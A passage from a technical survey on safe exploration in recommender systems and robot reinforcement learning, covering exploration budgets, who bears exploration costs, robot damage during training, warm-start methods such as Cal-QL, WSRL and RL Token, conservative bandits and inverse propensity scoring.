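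In a companion paper, *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) treat exploration as a limited budget. They aim to make as many new items as possible "discoverable," meaning that the main recommender picks them up and shows them a minimum number of times. Giving every item the same number of showings wastes some on items that would have succeeded anyway and some on items that never will, and it may leave a promising item just short of what it needs. They trained a model to predict each item's chance of becoming discoverable at different levels of traffic, and they allocate showings accordingly. Items with poor prospects still get some, in case the model is wrong about them.

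### Benefits that arrive later

In *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) dispute the assumption that exploration always harms users in the short term. They argue that people also value novelty and pleasant surprises, so exploration can improve a feed fairly soon. But the case for exploration rests mostly on benefits that take months to appear and that ordinary tests do not detect.

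Suppose exploration reduces the test group's viewing time by 0.2% in an ordinary A/B test, but the good videos it uncovers later increase everyone's by 1%. The control group gets the 1% too, so the test shows a 0.2% loss even though both groups are better off. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the videos as well as the users. They found a larger supply of popular videos, but that does not prove that viewers benefit, so they also ran a four-week experiment in which they removed part of the collection for some users. A larger collection was associated with higher engagement.

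Dividing the videos itself reduced viewing in a test at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported in *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Every group had the same recommendation policy, and only the share of creators whose posts a group could see differed. One group had access to 70% of creators and another, equally large, to 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known posts and finished 19.0% fewer of them, although it opened only 1.2% fewer. In a smaller group with access to 2% of creators, viewing time on such posts fell by 29.8%. Over the whole feed, the losses were about a tenth as large because people watched slightly more established content instead.

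When researchers compare two exploration policies this way, both groups suffer the same loss, and most of it cancels out of the result, but users still get a poorer selection during the test. Shen and colleagues calculate that each group would need 47% of all viewers and creators to keep the loss of viewing time on new posts below 5%, so a platform could run only one such test at a time.

They also measured what a larger catalog is worth. For each viewer they removed a different random part of it, so that every post stayed available to most people. Removing 10% reduced total viewing time by 1.18%, with a margin of error of 0.71 points, and removing 5% had no significant effect. The loss is small because a recommender shows only its best matches, and if one of them is missing, another is usually almost as good. Shen and colleagues model the loss from keeping a share $p$ of the catalog as

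$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that the best matches are less exceptional. They set $\alpha$ to 14.9 for viewing time, which reproduces the 12.3% loss in the group with one-seventh as many creators. The same value predicts a loss of 0.7% from removing 10% of the catalog, within the margin of error of what they observed.

The formula also implies a limit on the expected gain from exploration. If losing a tenth of the catalog reduces viewing time by about 1%, then growing the catalog by a tenth should increase it by roughly 1%, not 10%. This estimate applies to a random tenth, and new items may add more if nothing in the old catalog can replace them.

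*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the value of new content at Pinterest. One group of users saw only images and products that were on the site before the experiment began. The other group also saw new ones, but an equal amount of randomly chosen content was removed, so a larger catalog cannot explain the difference. The paper reports that the long-term gains in retention outweigh the short-term losses from exploring. In 2025, new content raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5%, several times the gain in other sessions. Merchants upload products in bulk, so a year-old catalog is a poor substitute for the current one.

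That comparison probably overstates the benefit of exploration, because the alternative was a site with no new content. Some new items would have found an audience without deliberate exploration. Pinterest had also changed its ranking models to reduce their bias toward old content. Gudmundsson and colleagues considered dividing both users and content, which would have measured exploration more directly. They decided against it because it required too many resources across Pinterest's many collections and, as at Snap, would have made the site worse for the people in the test.

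### Who bears the loss

These figures are averages over users, and the users harmed by exploration are often not the ones who benefit. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) describes exploration as a burden on the current user for the sake of future users. For example, a user who is shown a bad clip helps the system avoid showing it to others later.

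Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, show that minimizing total regret can put the whole burden of exploration on one group. Their simplest example has two equally large groups of users and three actions, which could be clips to recommend. Both groups can get clip 1, only group A can get clip 2, and only group B can get clip 3. The click rates are 3%, 4% and 6%, and the system already knows the last two. To learn the rate for clip 1, the system has to show that clip to somebody. Every 100 showings lose one click if the viewers are in group A and three if they are in group B. Total regret is therefore lowest when the system does all the testing on group A, which had the worse options to begin with, and group B benefits from the results without losing any clicks.

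Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret is unfair in this way, including a standard version of UCB. As an alternative, they compare each group's regret with what it would have been if the group had learned on its own. Their policy then maximizes

$$\sum_{g} \log\left(R_g^{\text{alone}} - R_g\right)$$

where $R_g$ is the regret of group $g$. If a group saves nothing by sharing data, its term is minus infinity, so the best solution gives every group some of the savings. In the example, some of the testing moves to group B. Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between people. It divided the savings more evenly among racial and age groups, and total regret increased only slightly.

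Deliberate exploration may not always be necessary. Raghavan studied a model in which rewards depend linearly on the features of users and actions. When those features vary enough, ordinary use gives a greedy system enough variety to learn from. The system then does almost as well as the best possible algorithm, and the harm that one group's presence causes another nearly disappears. Data from a real site would be needed to tell whether it has that much natural variety, and a new item that the ranking model never selects would not benefit from it.

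New users are especially exposed to bad recommendations because the system has no data on their tastes, so most of its early recommendations are guesses. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the types of users are known but a newcomer's type is not, and a bad recommendation can make the newcomer leave. In a broad range of cases, the best policy in this model explores for only a limited number of recommendations.

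Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, used existing records of movie ratings and music listening to look for the point at which users stop benefiting from more varied recommendations. They found that users with short histories reached it sooner than others did. The evidence is weak, because nobody in the study saw the recommendations. The researchers judged a list mainly by whether it contained the item the user chose next in the records. A list of unfamiliar songs scores badly on that measure even if the user would have enjoyed them.

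Creators lose out when a recommender doesn't explore, because nobody finds their first posts. At Pinterest, the number of content providers with more than a set share of total engagement rose by 99% between 2024 and 2025, while the company was expanding exploration and reducing bias in its models. Creators can also lose out during an experiment. In the Snap test, creators whose posts reached only 10% of viewers got 32.1% less viewing time on new posts than creators with access to 70%, and they submitted 2.4% fewer posts. A short test that tracks only viewers would not detect this drop in submissions.

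Engagement figures can also miss harm to viewers. Someone who keeps watching out of habit after several unpleasant clips looks the same in the data as someone who enjoyed them. Schnabel and colleagues asked people for their opinion, but only about choosing a single film. The live tests measured viewing time, sessions and interactions that the platform counts as satisfied. They provide good evidence that cautious exploration does not drive many people away, but very little evidence about distress or wasted time that users put up with.

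### Wear, breakages and collisions

Exploration on a robot can do damage even when no single action is dangerous. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes what learning did to a small four-legged robot that weighs 1.2 kilograms, has 3D-printed legs and eight motors, and costs about $2,200 in parts. The robot learned to walk back and forth from its own physical experience in runs of 80 minutes. In all five runs with SARSA(λ), a simple algorithm that used epsilon-greedy exploration, it was walking at 2 to 4 centimeters per second after about an hour. It chose a movement every half second and picked at random about a quarter of the time, making roughly 2,400 random choices per run.

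Repeated impacts wore holes in the feet, so the team covered them with soft plastic "socks." During development, a hip cover broke and leg housings cracked under accumulated stress. The feet also ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed their grip and so altered the task while the robot was learning it. A cheaper version, with about $500 of parts, needed roughly twice the torque that its knee motors could sustain and repeatedly gave overheating warnings. In a stress test with the joints held still under a heavy load, one of its motors shut down after about 30 minutes.

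Lupu and colleagues shortened the period of random movement at the start of learning, partly to protect the robot. Soft actor-critic, the second algorithm they tested, normally begins with 5,000 random steps, which take about ten minutes. They reduced this to 2,000 steps, or about four minutes, and the robot learned to walk about as well. The robot walked better with soft actor-critic than with SARSA(λ), but it still needed more human help because it moved more and got tangled in its cables more often.

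The three sets of runs, one with SARSA(λ) and two with soft actor-critic, total 15 runs and 20 hours. One leg broke in that time. A missing screw may have contributed, and the repair took less than ten minutes. If breakages happen independently and at a constant rate, one in 20 hours is compatible with anything from one every four hours to one every 800 hours. The robot was also built to survive exploration, with oversized motors, joints that cannot make the legs collide, and the ability to keep walking on its back. Lupu and colleagues expect that making more complex robots as tolerant could take much more work.

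Larger robots can damage their surroundings. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three accidents from experiments with a robot arm and a two-armed robot on wheels. Unlike the other systems described so far, this one uses a coding agent built on a language model whose weights never change. The agent writes programs that control the robot, runs them, observes the results, and revises both the programs and its written notes. This is still online learning, because the robot's behavior changes with the results of its own actions.

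Each accident led to a new rule:

- The wheeled robot turned on the spot and the rear of its base hit a cabinet. From then on, the agent checked every movement of the base against the whole area that the base would sweep.
- The same robot overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting, and stopped. A human operator told the agent to have the robot stand up first, and the agent kept that as a rule.
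- The arm took up an unusual posture and its elbow hit a camera. The agent recalibrated the camera and afterward planned only ordinary postures that kept the arm clear of it.

Later, the agent declined to pick up a banana in front of that camera because its forearm would have passed within about a centimeter of the camera, and it asked the operator to move the banana. A written rule can prevent a repeat after one accident, whereas a learner that adjusts its value estimates in small steps may need several accidents. But the rule covers only the kind of accident that prompted it, and it cannot prevent the first one. Three examples are too few to show how often this method causes collisions, or whether it causes fewer than reinforcement learning.

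Falls are a particular danger for robots that walk upright. According to *Robot Crash Course* (2025), earlier experiments with one two-legged robot caused the most damage to its head, followed by the shoulders and elbows. The researchers then trained the robot in simulation to fall more softly, weighting impacts to the head four times as heavily as impacts to the legs. Because they used the real robot only to test the resulting policy, most of the practice falls did not damage it.

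Researchers usually count falls during training in simulation as well. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot using a learning policy and a recovery controller that takes over when the robot is about to fall. Training with a controller that was bad at preventing falls led to about three times as many falls as ordinary training without one. The paper leaves hardware tests for future work. Researchers can use simulation to compare how often the robot falls under different methods, but not to measure the resulting damage or repair time.

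This evidence can't be used to estimate injuries to people, because the accidents above damaged machines and objects, mostly in laboratories where an operator was supervising. A 1.2-kilogram walker breaking its leg is also weak evidence about what a heavy wheeled robot might do in a home, where the people nearby have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Why averages work for a feed and mislead for a robot

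An average over $n$ independent observations has a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single observation. Suppose each exploratory clip wastes three seconds of a viewer's time on average, with a standard deviation of ten seconds. After a million showings to different people, the operator knows the average loss to within about two hundredths of a second. No single viewer can lose enough time to change it much. The average can still hide a group that loses more than the others, but with this much data the operator can calculate a separate average for new users or for any other large group.

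Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on each attempt, and each breakage costs $2,200. The true average loss is $2.20 per attempt. An experiment of 300 attempts has a 74% chance of no breakages, which would give a measured average of zero. A single breakage would give $7.33, so no possible result is close to the true average. After 300 attempts without a breakage, the researchers could rule out only breakage rates above about 1%, ten times the true rate.

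The average is more useful for a large fleet. If 96 robots each made 1,000 attempts, the owner could expect about 96 breakages and could estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. That calculation assumes the robots fail independently, but robots with the same policy make the same mistakes, so one bad update could damage many of them on the same day. A bad update to a feed also reaches everyone at once, but engineers can restore the old policy, and most viewers will have lost only a few seconds.

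For a laboratory with one robot, the average matters less than the chance that the robot finishes training undamaged, which falls from 74% over 300 attempts to 37% over 1,000.

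## Starting from recorded data or simulation

A robot that starts with random movements can break before it learns anything useful, and a recommender that starts with random clips can drive away its first users. Engineers can avoid much of this with a warm start, in which they train a policy on recorded data or in a simulator before it continues learning online.

Pretraining on recorded data can give a policy a large head start. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) compared learning methods on 11 simulated tasks, such as walking through a maze or opening a door. The tasks reward only success, and soft actor-critic without pretraining averaged 4 points out of 100 when training ended. Three pretraining methods produced policies that averaged 42 to 50 points before their first online attempt.

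A policy pretrained on recorded data or in simulation still makes some mistakes early in online learning. Recorded data and simulations always leave out some actions or situations, and a good policy can get worse when online learning begins.

### Imitating demonstrations

The simplest warm start is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy what a person did. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An operator steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. The model then learns to predict the operator's next movement from one moment of the recording. The data suit the robot well because they come from the same machine. But every recording needs a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the gripper is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings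 are useful.

Demonstrations mostly show the task going well. If a policy cloned from them drifts a centimeter away from every recorded path, it has no example to follow, and its next movement may take it further away. Cloning also produces no value estimates, so an online learner has to build them from its own attempts.

Adding demonstrations to the training data does not replace a pretrained policy. SERL, a system for reinforcement learning on real robots, mixes recorded data with new experience but starts with an untrained policy. Liu and colleagues gave it 20 demonstrations of each task. After eight minutes of training, it inserted a USB plug in 20 of 50 attempts and never inserted a power plug, while their own method inserted the power plug every time. After 35 minutes, it had not learned to hang up a spoon. They say such training needs outside correction partly because wrong value estimates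 can make the policy keep moving the arm away from its target.

### Learning from logs

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, so it can learn from failures and improve on the recorded behavior. However, it makes the problem of overrated actions worse. The learner may give its highest value estimate to an action that never appears in the data, and it cannot try that action to correct the estimate.

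A recommender's logs contain no click data for items the site never showed. Suppose the best current clip has a click rate of 5%, and viewers would click each of 1,000 unshown clips 4% of the time. A model predicts the unshown clips' click rates from their titles and topics, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest prediction will be about 7.2% on average, so a policy that picks the clip with the highest predicted rate will replace the 5% clip with one that gets 4%.

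Logs can also be incomplete for clips that the site did show. If the old system showed a cooking clip only to people who watch cooking videos, the clip's click rate is a poor guide to how everyone else would respond. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's reward from old logs, cannot recover the missing responses. A user simulator built from the same logs has the same gap.

The usual remedy is pessimism about unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

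$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

Here $D$ is the recorded data, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The term lowers the estimates for actions the policy would choose and raises them for actions in the data, so an unrecorded action needs a much higher prediction to be chosen. A sufficiently pessimistic recommender would avoid the early loss by continuing to show the 5% clip, but it would do the same if one of the other 1,000 clips had a true click rate of 6%, and so would fail to discover the better clip.

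### Training in simulation

In a simulator, the policy can try actions that are missing from the recorded data, and a collision causes no injury or damage. But training reinforces whatever works in the simulator, including behavior that works only because the simulator is inaccurate. For example, if a simulated car's tires grip better than real ones, the policy will learn to brake too late.

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three physical robots. The policies trained in simulation succeeded there but did worse on the real robots. A robot arm found the cube it was supposed to lift but often failed to grasp it, mainly because the simulator misrepresented contact between gripper and cube and real camera images looked different from simulated ones. A remote-controlled race car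 often overshot its parking spot. A four-legged robot also did worse, although the researchers had deliberately trained it on a narrow range of speeds to leave room for improvement.

Engineers can make a policy less dependent on one simulator's errors by randomly varying properties such as friction across simulated copies. As and colleagues trained one policy for the four-legged robot with 128 such copies and another with 8,192. The two did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot, the policy trained with 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward.

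### The drop when online learning begins

A pretrained policy that performs acceptably on its first day can get much worse once it starts learning online, usually because its value estimates were trained on data that differs from the new data.

Nakamoto and colleagues found one reason a policy trained offline with CQL can get worse when it starts learning online. CQL's pessimism can push its value estimates far below any reward the policy would really earn. Suppose a robot's usual move has a true value of 0.40, but CQL estimates it at 0.10. While exploring, the robot tries a worse move with a true value of 0.20. The new experience raises the estimate for that move to about 0.20, twice the estimate for the usual move, so the policy switches to it. In their experiments, performance recovered as the estimates rose to a realistic scale.

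Their method, Cal-QL, prevents the estimates from falling that far. It replaces the first expectation in the CQL term with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),\, V^{\mu}(s)\right)\right]$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the value that the recorded behavior achieved from state $s$. Once an estimate is below that value, the pessimistic term stops pushing it down. If the recorded behavior earned 0.30 in the example, the usual move would keep an estimate of about 0.30 and the worse move would no longer look attractive.

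The change takes one line of code. On the 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 during online learning, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. Cal-QL's regret averaged 0.22 and CQL's 0.41, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. In a task that required turning a pen with a robotic hand, Cal-QL's score rose from 79 to 99 while CQL's fell from 55 to 13. Cal-QL helped most when the recordings covered a narrow range of behavior. With varied data, CQL's estimates were already on a realistic scale and the two methods did about equally well.

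Cal-QL still trained on the old recordings alongside the new experience. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without the recordings. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and another offline method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also dropped, then returned to its starting level but barely rose above it.

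Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to a "downward spiral." Suppose a good move takes the robot to a position slightly outside the recordings, where a pessimistic network estimates the value at 0.05 instead of 0.40. Updates carry that error back to the good move and the moves before it, so the policy starts to avoid a path that works.

Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL) lets the pretrained policy act for 5,000 steps before any training. These steps give the learner data on how the policy behaves in the real task, so it can correct its value estimates before the policy changes much. WSRL then trains with a fast version of soft actor-critic, without the pretraining data or pessimistic value estimates.

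On a real robot arm inserting a block with pegs, WSRL improved a pretrained policy from 13 successes in 20 attempts to 20 in 20. This took 18 minutes, including 11 for the initial 5,000 steps. SERL, which had the same recorded data but no pretrained policy, failed all 20 attempts after 50 minutes. WSRL's improvement over the pretrained policy is unlikely to be luck, though 20 successes in 20 attempts are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%.

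In simulation, WSRL's performance still dropped at first, then recovered quickly. Zhou and colleagues think some loss may be unavoidable in tasks where a tiny change in movement turns success into failure. Even a quick recovery does not make the drop safe, because a real robot can still hit something while performance is down.

### What later studies found

The drop still appeared after 2024. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that continuing training with IQL made policies worse in almost every simulated task, contrary to earlier reports. In one walking task, performance fell sharply and ended above its starting level only after a million steps. Continuing with Cal-QL improved the policy in more cases.

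As and colleagues found a similar spiral on their robots, but with estimates that were too high instead of too low. A policy trained in simulation reaches real situations in which its value estimates are wrong. Updates strengthen the actions with overestimated values, and those actions lead to still less familiar situations. Their remedy is to correct the value estimates many times before each change to the policy. In an approximate analysis, the distortion of a policy update is at most

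$$\beta \, c \, q^{M} e$$

where $e$ is the current error of the value estimates, $q$ is the fraction of it that remains after one correction, $M$ is the number of corrections before each policy update, $\beta$ is the size of the policy's learning steps and $c$ measures how sensitive the policy is to the estimates. If each correction removes a tenth of the error, one correction leaves 90% of it and 20 leave about 12%.

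In the real experiments, a learner that updated its policy after every correction failed to improve on any of the three robots. One that waited for 20 corrections and took smaller steps improved on all of them. Both learners started with data from the unchanged pretrained policy, so starting with this data was not enough by itself. It helped the four-legged robot and the race car, but the arm learned well without it. With the full recipe, the arm reached an almost perfect success rate in roughly ten minutes, including resets.

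In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) predicted that learners should stay close to the pretrained policy if it gets more reward than the recorded behavior did, and should keep using the recorded data if it gets less. They tested this on 63 combinations of simulated task, dataset and pretraining method. The results matched the prediction in 45 cases and were the opposite of it in only three.

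The same experiments showed that preventing the drop can limit later improvement. Where the pretrained policy was the better starting point, continuing with a pessimistic offline method reduced the early loss most. But in 27 of 32 such cases, collecting data first, as WSRL does, gave better results because the policy could improve further. Strong pessimism helped mainly when the policy was already close to the best possible.

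In 13 of the 23 cases where the pretrained policy was the worse starting point, learning from the recordings worked better after the neural networks were reset to random values. Resetting them is acceptable in a simulator, but on a robot it brings back the random movements that the warm start was meant to avoid. An engineer who selects a method by its final score could therefore choose one that is dangerous early in training.

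*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the right amount of pessimism also depends on whether the task changes. In its simulated tests, the most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the recorded data, and the most optimistic one did best when the task's physics and rewards had changed. The method trains a pool of policies and lets a contextual bandit choose among them at every step. This postpones the decision about how pessimistic to be until there is evidence, but the bandit has to try some unsuitable policies to get that evidence.

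*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained value estimates with random ones on six simulated robot tasks, starting from the same pretrained policy in both cases. The pretrained estimates helped little and sometimes slowed learning. They predict the reward the old policy will get, but fine-tuning requires estimates of the reward an improved policy could get. This mismatch persisted even when the old policy succeeded almost every time.

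*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes keeping the old value estimates but training a second set before the policy starts changing. The training data include new attempts by the pretrained policy. Dong and colleagues instead train several policies on the same demonstrations and let all of them act, which gives the new estimates more varied actions to compare. Their method improved results by 26% on average over pretraining the estimates directly, but a robot has to carry out the extra attempts.

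Some methods keep training part of the policy to imitate the available data throughout online learning, which can erase what that part learned from the original recordings. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found that once those recordings are gone, that part starts copying the learner's own recent attempts. Its actions become less varied, so they provide less information for training the value estimates. Freezing that part after pretraining gave much better results across seven groups of simulated tasks.

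These measurements all come from simulated or physical robots, so we can't tell from them how large the drop would be in a live recommender. The same mechanisms could cause a drop there, since a recommender policy trained on logs also starts with unreliable estimates for items the old system rarely showed.

### RL Token: leaving the large model alone

One way to protect a pretrained policy is to leave it unchanged and learn only corrections to it. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg et al., 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The company's earlier method, RECAP, retrains all of the model's billions of parameters, which is too slow for a robot that should improve within hours.

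Training has four stages:

1. Operators record one to ten hours of demonstrations for a task, and the engineers train the VLA on them. They also train a small network to compress the VLA's internal data into a short list of numbers, the "RL token," from which another network must be able to reconstruct the original. They then freeze the VLA and the compression network.
2. The VLA performs the task by itself for a set number of steps. This warm-up phase gives the learner examples of competent behavior before it controls anything.
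3. Two small networks start learning. The critic estimates the value of a sequence of movements, and the actor chooses the sequence. The actor receives the RL token, the robot's own position readings and the VLA's proposed movements, and it outputs an edited version that covers the next fifth of a second.
4. The robot practices while a person marks each attempt as a success or failure and takes over when necessary. The networks train on everything recorded so far, including the warm-up and the person's corrections.

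Training focuses on the hardest part of each task, such as the moment when a screwdriver tip meets the screw. The vision-language-action (VLA) model handles the rest, and during training a person decides when to hand control to the actor.

A penalty keeps the actor close to the VLA's proposal. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-Q(x,a) + \beta \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2\right]$$

where $x$ is what the actor observes, $a$ is its chosen sequence, $\tilde{a}$ is the VLA's proposal and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the critic's estimate rises steadily by $g$ for each unit of movement in some direction. The best distance from the proposal is then $g/(2\beta)$, so doubling $\beta$ halves it. When the critic finds little difference between movements, the actor stays near the proposal, and it moves further away only as the predicted benefit grows. An actor that simply copied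 the proposal would also have a low penalty, so in half of the training examples Xu and colleagues hide the proposal from it.

Even with the penalty, a critic that badly overrates a movement can still pull the actor far from the proposal, so the penalty is not a safety limit. To make such errors less likely, the method trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to calculate the values it learns from.

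In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), training raised the success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20% to 65%. Across all four tasks, which also included fastening a zip tie and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable, the robot performed the hardest stage up to three times as fast. The median Ethernet insertion took 228 time steps (about 4.6 seconds at 50 steps per second) with the vision-language-action (VLA) model alone, 146 (about 2.9 seconds) with a human operator and 66 (about 1.3 seconds) after training. The training used 15 minutes of robot data but took two hours, mostly because of resets and other overhead.

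Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the Ethernet task. Removing the penalty reduced performance the most, because the actor then had to search through all possible movements with only the critic to guide it. Hiding the proposal from the actor left final performance equally good, but the robot learned more slowly and failed considerably more often during training.

Staying near the VLA's proposal limits what the robot can learn. Xu and colleagues compared their method, RL Token, with DSRL, which changes only the random input from which the VLA generates its movements. DSRL can therefore choose only movements that the VLA would already produce. It learned steadily and succeeded about as often as RL Token on the Ethernet task, but it gained much less speed. RL Token's looser penalty let the robot press on the connector and wiggle it until it slid in, which no operator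 had demonstrated. But RL Token still searches only near the VLA's proposals, so if the VLA approaches a socket from the wrong side, small edits are unlikely to correct the approach. The actor also cannot use any detail that the frozen compression network leaves out, however long it practices.

The method reduces practice time more than it reduces human work. A person still has to record the demonstrations, mark the results and supervise the robot.

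### Where robots should practice

Researchers disagree about whether this practice should take place on real robots. Kyle Vedder argues for simulation in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of large language models, which first learned by imitating text and then by reinforcement learning in environments that score their answers. Imitation left those models prone to confident errors, and reinforcement learning removed most of them. Robot models that learn by imitation are also unreliable, and Vedder considers it unrealistic for people to correct them by hand on every new task. Vedder instead proposes building simulations from real situations, training the models there with reinforcement learning, and then returning them to real robots.

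Starting in simulation lets a policy practice a lot before it controls a real robot. Even at real-time speed, 8,192 simulated robots gather about 137 hours of experience per minute, and their falls don't break anything.

The same shortage of data leads As and colleagues to a different conclusion. They expect that future robots will have to learn from their own experience, because robotics has no equivalent of the internet's supply of text and simulators are never perfect. Physical Intelligence also wants its robots to keep improving on the job.

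The comparison with language models is weakest for tasks in which objects touch, because a simulator can only approximate how a plug catches on a rim, whereas a program can check the answer to a sum exactly. In the experiments by As and colleagues, the real robot arm failed at grasping. The wiggle that helped with the Ethernet plug depends on a slight give in the parts, which a simulator would need to reproduce closely for a policy to learn the same wiggle.

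Their experiments show that real-world practice improved policies trained in today's simulators. They do not show that it is better than spending the same effort on a more accurate simulator, which would require a direct comparison on the same tasks. The two sides also agree more than they seem to, since As and colleagues consider learning from scratch on a real robot unsafe and wasteful, and do most of the training in simulation.

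A sensible way to prevent damage is to use simulation for whatever the simulator reproduces accurately and practice on the real robot only for the rest. In the four RL Token tasks, which take 30 to 120 seconds each, the part that needed real practice typically lasted 5 to 20 seconds.

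## Keeping a recommender no worse than the system it replaces

The operator of a recommender usually has a working system already and knows from months of use how much reward it earns. The operator can therefore limit how far reward may fall below that level while a new policy learns. Conservative bandits explore on the live site but return to the old policy whenever losses approach the limit. Off-policy methods use recorded data to check that a new policy is good enough before it goes live.

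### A budget for exploration

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a manager who wants to try new content on a website but can never afford to be more than 10% behind on revenue. They require that at every round $t$

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \geq (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

where $\mu_{a_s}$ is the average reward of the action taken in round $s$, $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the baseline action, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the manager is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the budget for exploration. Each baseline showing adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it.

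Suppose α is 5%. Each baseline showing then adds 5% of $\mu_0$, and each showing that earns nothing uses up 95% of $\mu_0$. It takes 19 baseline showings to offset one that earns nothing, so if a new item may earn nothing, it can get at most about one showing in 20. Better items use up less. In the earlier example, the current item had a click rate of 5% and most of the new ones had 4%. Each showing of a 4% item uses up 15% of $\mu_0$, so one showing in four could go to it if the operator knew its click rate.

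The operator does not know the budget, so Conservative UCB relies on the lowest estimate that is plausible given the data. Before showing an item selected by UCB, the algorithm calculates what this estimate would be afterwards. If the result is not negative, it shows the item. Otherwise it shows the baseline item, and the budget grows. The algorithm assumes that an untested item has zero reward, so exploration starts slowly and speeds up as results come in.

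This protection adds regret on the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ for $K$ new items. With 20 items, a baseline click rate of 5% and an α of 5%, the added regret is 8,000, compared with an ordinary regret, $\sqrt{KT}$, of about 4,500 over a million rounds. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. Wu and colleagues prove that some such penalty is unavoidable in the worst case. A simpler plan, which shows only the baseline item until the budget covers all later exploration, does worse because it multiplies the ordinary regret instead of adding to it.

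*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to items described by features, so a click on one item also gives information about similar ones. The extra regret then stops growing with time. In simulations with 100 items, where the baseline was the tenth best, ordinary UCB broke the limit in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. The conservative version never broke it, but at first it only followed the baseline.

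The limit applies to the total so far, so unused budget carries over. After 19 days of showing only the baseline, a site could earn nothing on the twentieth day and still meet a 5% limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit to each round separately. This prevents such a day, but it also stops the site from showing any item that might earn nothing, unless the item is similar enough to tested ones to support a better estimate.

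Other versions change what the limit measures:

- *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits losses in the reward actually received, where earlier work limited losses in expected reward. It assumes that the baseline pays a fixed amount each time, which clicks do not. At a click rate of 5%, even the old policy would get less than 95% of its expected clicks in more than a third of all blocks of 1,000 showings.
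- *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) lets the total expected loss grow only with the logarithm of time. Under a 5% limit, the permitted loss keeps growing in proportion to traffic, from 2,500 clicks after a million showings to 25,000 after ten million.
- *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) deals with systems that show two items and learn which one the user prefers. Only the better item of each pair counts toward the limit, so a pair that includes the baseline item always complies and the other place is free for testing. This fits the earlier finding that people tolerate one or two random films in a panel of five.

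The budget is harder to calculate for a sequence of choices, because a bad recommendation can also reduce the reward from the baseline recommendations that follow it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore compares the learner's total reward so far with the baseline's expected total over the same number of steps.

### Estimating a policy's reward from another policy's records

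The standard method of off-policy evaluation is inverse propensity scoring, which estimates a new policy's reward without showing its recommendations to anyone. The propensity $p_i$ is the probability with which the old policy chose the recorded action $a_i$ for a user with features $x_i$. The estimate for a new policy π is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

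Suppose the old policy showed clip A 99% of the time and clip B 1% of the time, and the new policy would always show B. In 10,000 records, B was shown 100 times and clicked five times. Each record of B has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and each record of A has a weight of 0, so the new policy's estimated click rate is 5 × 100 / 10,000, or 5%. The weights correct for how rarely the old policy chose B, so the estimate is right on average, but one more click would have raised it to 6%.

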